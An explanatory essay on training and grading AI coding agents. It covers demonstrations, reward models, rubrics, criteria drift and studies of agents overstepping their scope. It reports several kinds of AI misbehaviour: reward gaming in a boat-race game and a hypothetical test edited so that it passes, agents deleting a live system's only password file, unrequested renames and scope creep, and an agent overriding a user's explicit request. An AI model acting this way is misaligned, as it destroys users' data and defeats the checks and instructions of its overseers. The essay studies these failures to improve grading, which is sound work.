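OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company still writes explicit rules for very capable models because intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs people want, and because people can't dispute a rule that nobody has written down. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution, which needs later rulings on unforeseen cases. The company also doubts that explicit rules will ever cover everything that matters about a model's behaviour.

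OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the document. Training can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers elsewhere. Ryle's chess player could recite good maxims and still play badly. Similarly, a model that has learned the sentence "consider the user's intent" may still apply it badly, so it also needs practice on cases.

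### Demonstrations, comparisons and rubrics

Suppose a test fails in an online shop's code because the program accepts expired vouchers. A developer asks an agent to fix the failing test. The agent adds a check of the expiry date, and the test passes. It also renames the function from `chk` to `voucher_is_valid` and updates every place in the project that uses it. The new name is better, but the developer didn't ask for the change.

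One way to teach an agent what to do in such cases is by *demonstration*:

1. Developers of the model collect requests like this one.
2. Skilled people carry them out, and the developers record what they do.
3. Training adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the recorded steps.

A recording of someone doing a task can show an agent habits that the person has never put into words, such as always looking for other uses of a function before changing it. But the recording doesn't show the person's reasons. If a programmer leaves the name `chk` alone, she may know that another team relies on it, or she may not care about names. The recording also leaves out anything she learned away from the task, such as in a conversation over lunch.

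With *comparisons*, people only have to recognise good work:

1. The model attempts the same request twice.
2. A rater picks the better attempt.
3. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give higher scores to attempts that raters prefer.
4. The first model practises, and training reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly.

If *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of two attempts, a common formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is

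P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the patch that leaves the name alone. The formula then scores that patch ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the one that changes it. The gap would be the same if every rater were nearly indifferent, or if 60% came from projects where a new name breaks other programs and 40% from projects where tidying up is welcome. In the second case, the reward model learns to score renaming slightly lower, which suits neither group. It could learn to distinguish the two kinds of project only if the records showed which kind each rater had in mind.

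In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on demonstrations written by about 40 contractors and on the contractors' rankings of answers. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their judgement shaped the model, although most of its users were other people with different habits.

A *rubric* can give separate credit for each thing that matters. During training, a grader, usually another language model, checks each attempt against the list, and training reinforces the attempts with the highest scores. If *cᵢ* is 1 when an attempt meets criterion *i* and 0 when it doesn't, and *wᵢ* is the weight of that criterion, then

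score = Σ *wᵢcᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

A rubric for the voucher repair might give 5 points for passing the test, 3 for handling vouchers without an expiry date and 2 for clear names. Suppose both patches pass the test and handle those vouchers. The patch that keeps `chk` scores 8, and the patch that renames it scores 10. If another team's program calls `chk`, the second patch breaks that program, but training will still favour the second patch because no criterion covers other programs.

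Rubrics capture whatever their writers can put into words, which is more than a choice between two patches reveals. They omit what the writers didn't think of, and the grader may read a criterion differently from the person who wrote it. In 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions, including many that a program can't mark. Language models wrote the rubrics with the help of reference answers, so an expert's knowledge could enter the rubrics only if it showed in those answers.

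Economists have found that paying people for what is easy to measure can harm the parts of their work that are hard to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a garage that pays its mechanics for each repair, which encourages them to recommend unnecessary repairs. It may be better to pay less for each repair, even though the garage wants repairs done. Similarly, the writer of the voucher rubric could remove the 2 points for clear names if the grader can't check whether a new name causes damage.

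### Graders who change their minds

People who write rubrics before seeing any results may not yet know what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners check a language model's work with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and turns them into automatic checks. The model's task was to pick out names of people, companies and other things from 100 tweets.

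The participants needed criteria to grade, but they discovered some of them by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants had required every item in the output to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require it only for most items. Shankar and colleagues call such changes *criteria drift*.

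This drift may mean that the participants realised, after seeing the model's outputs, that their first rule was stricter than they needed. It may also mean that they lowered their standards to suit a model that couldn't meet them. The grades alone don't show which happened. Even steady grades can misrepresent what a grader thinks, since one participant admitted to giving bad grades to stay consistent with earlier ones.

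Graders can also agree on the wording of a criterion but mean different things by it. All the participants had a rule against hashtags in the output. When a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave out Nike altogether, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check for the # character, which suited only the second.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully decide on their criteria before judging any output. A study of nine people working on an unfamiliar task can't establish that in general, and someone who has graded the same kind of work for years may have little left to discover. GPT-4, which is now old, wrote the criteria and checks, but a better model would not have settled what the two participants meant by "no hashtags". For training, it seems sensible to grade a sample, revise the rubric, and then regrade the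 sample. Otherwise the early and late grades reward different things.

### Labelling the renamed function

A grader who has to judge the voucher repair can see the request, the patch and the test. These may not be enough to decide whether the agent should have renamed the function:

| Fact missing from the request | Label for the renaming | Where an agent might find the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The team has already agreed on the new name, and the test uses it | Required | In the test |
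| Only one file uses the function, and the team likes small improvements | Allowed | In the code and the contribution rules |
| A colleague is rewriting the same file this week | Needs permission | In open pull requests, or nowhere |
| A partner's app calls `chk`, and the shop has promised to keep that name | Forbidden | In a contract the agent can't open |

The agent could make the same rename in all four projects. If the training data contains only the patches and the labels, it pairs one action with four different labels and gives the model no way to tell the cases apart. Suppose the rename is fine in 70 of 100 projects and harmful in the other 30. The model would then make the fewest mistakes by always renaming, but it would still be wrong in 30 projects.

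More labels of the same kind won't help. Choosing a single label such as "allowed" because it fits most projects would even teach the model to rename things without asking, although a bad change may do far more harm than an unnecessary question.

A label should therefore record which fact decided it and whether the agent could have found that fact. When the agent could have read a rule and didn't, training should teach it to look. But if the agent could have learned about the partner's app only through a phone call, labeling the change "forbidden" penalizes it for something it couldn't know, and may just teach it to avoid changing names. It would be fairer to judge whether the agent took a reasonable risk.

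The grading guide in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) also covers how precise the request was, since "fix the build" gives an agent more freedom than "fix this test". Other factors are which systems the agent touched, whether it could undo its actions, and what the user had already approved. Graders distinguish between the requested work, side changes it needs, and changes that expand its scope. An unrequested change counts as less serious if the agent clearly reports it and explains how to reverse it, but only if it can be reversed. Many small unrequested changes together count as a more serious departure.

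For the voucher repair, a useful record might look like this:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Fix one failing test |
| Action | Renamed a function and updated its uses in this project |
| Label | Needs permission |
| Deciding fact | A colleague is rewriting the same file |
| Could the agent have found it? | Yes, in an open pull request |
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, in a few minutes |
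| Did the agent report it? | Yes, in its summary |
| Earlier approvals | None |
| Other graders | Two of five chose "allowed" |

The last row matters because a majority vote would hide the disagreement. The two graders may have missed the pull request, or they may think that a colleague can easily cope with a new name. More information would settle the disagreement in the first case, but in the second the team has to decide how it wants to work.

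Graders don't agree perfectly even when researchers have marked the boundaries in advance. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents take unauthorised actions during harmless tasks. Relabelling 50 runs gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If chance would produce 50% agreement, 0.73 corresponds to agreement on about 87% of the runs (0.5 + 0.73 × 0.5). Their cases included plain damage such as deleted passwords, so graders would probably disagree more about something subtler, such as a new name.

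### Literal readings and invented wishes

An agent that follows a request too literally can produce something useless. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount that OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to finish the race. The system instead scored points by circling around a few targets and never finished. An agent asked to fix the voucher test could likewise edit the test to accept expired vouchers, so that the test passes while the shop keeps losing money.

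Literal readings are useful, however, because they leave decisions with the requester. If a user tells an agent to delete some tests, graders using the guide in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* must treat the deletion as authorised and not judge whether it was wise. An agent that refused because it had decided what the user "really" needed would be hard to direct. An agent can still warn the user before it deletes the tests.

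An agent can also make the opposite error and act on a plausible guess about what somebody might want. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a reviewing model and a critic discuss a coding agent's work. One task was to let Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, write tables with several header rows in a certain text format. An agent working alone passed the hidden tests with a 24-line patch. With the reviewer and critic, it wrote a 32-line patch that failed them. The reviewer had asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately, so the agent added a method for reading tables and removed an existing setting.

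*Adversarial Review* treats the extra work as scope creep. But Astropy's code for this format now has a `read()` method too, so the reviewer may have correctly guessed a real need that the agent then implemented badly. The hidden tests can show that the patch was faulty, but they can't show that the feature was unwanted.

An agent can use a guess about someone's wishes to choose between ways of doing what the person asked, as when it repairs the voucher check instead of weakening the test. It can also use the guess as a reason to do something else, such as adding a feature. The 2025 version of the Model Spec permits the first use and restricts the second. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for example, the assistant may suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

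It is usually safer for an agent to use its guesses about what a user wants to rule actions out than to add new ones. Wrongly keeping a file leaves an unnecessary file behind, while wrongly deleting it may destroy something the user wanted. Some tasks do need extra steps, though. For example, an agent that switched a shared podcast to mono had to start it again, although nobody had told it to.

### Why a missing prohibition can cost more

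If the developer forgets to say that vouchers without an expiry date should stay valid, the result lacks that rule. A customer complains, somebody adds the rule, and the shop has lost some time and perhaps a few sales. The loss is often about as large as the work needed to fix the omission.

When instructions leave out a prohibition, an agent may damage things that existed before the task began. In one scenario by Qu and colleagues, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four agent programs in their illustration deleted the passwords. Tidying five files saves the user a minute at most, but the possible damage depends on what the agent can access.

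Such damage is also easy to overlook, because people check whether they got what they asked for, and the folder does look tidy. The user may not notice the missing passwords until the system needs them.

A missing requirement can do more harm than a missing prohibition. If nobody asks for a check on who may see a page and the developer leaves it out, the shop may reveal one client's discounts to another for months. A name change that the instructions should have forbidden may take minutes to undo. Missing prohibitions are worse mainly when the action is irreversible and nobody is watching for it.

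A requester can state what is allowed instead of listing every forbidden action. The instruction "Delete only `scratch.tmp` and `.DS_Store`" protects the other three files and any file the user has forgotten about. When Qu and colleagues included a statement of what the user had consented to, Claude Code never overstepped in the scenarios they compared. When they removed only that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of them.

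*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports a similar effect for three coding agents, which each attempted 128 tasks. With the original requests, 13, 54 and 24 of the tasks ended with changes outside the authorised scope, compared with none when the scope was stated. Stating the scope also raised the share of tasks in which Claude Code reached the correct final state from 25% to 94%, and Codex from 34% to 99%. Qwen Code reached it in only 49%, partly because it kept trying to write to a memory file, was refused, and left tasks unfinished.

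Both studies probably overestimate how well statements of scope work, because the researchers knew where the boundaries were. A real requester may draw them in the wrong place. If he allows changes only to the voucher file and the error is elsewhere, the agent has to come back and ask. Qu and colleagues also chose scenarios in which a reckless agent would do more damage than a careful one, so agents probably overstep less often in ordinary work.

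Stating the scope of a task in the prompt helps an agent with that task, but it doesn't teach the agent to infer the scope by itself. Qu and colleagues suspect that agents stop inferring boundaries once the prompt spells them out. Training examples should therefore include requests both with and without stated boundaries. Otherwise, an agent may learn to be careful only when reminded.

The program around a model can also enforce expectations that the model hasn't learned. In the same tests, agents overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs with OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, and in 5.4% to 27.7% with three more permissive programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which program ran it.
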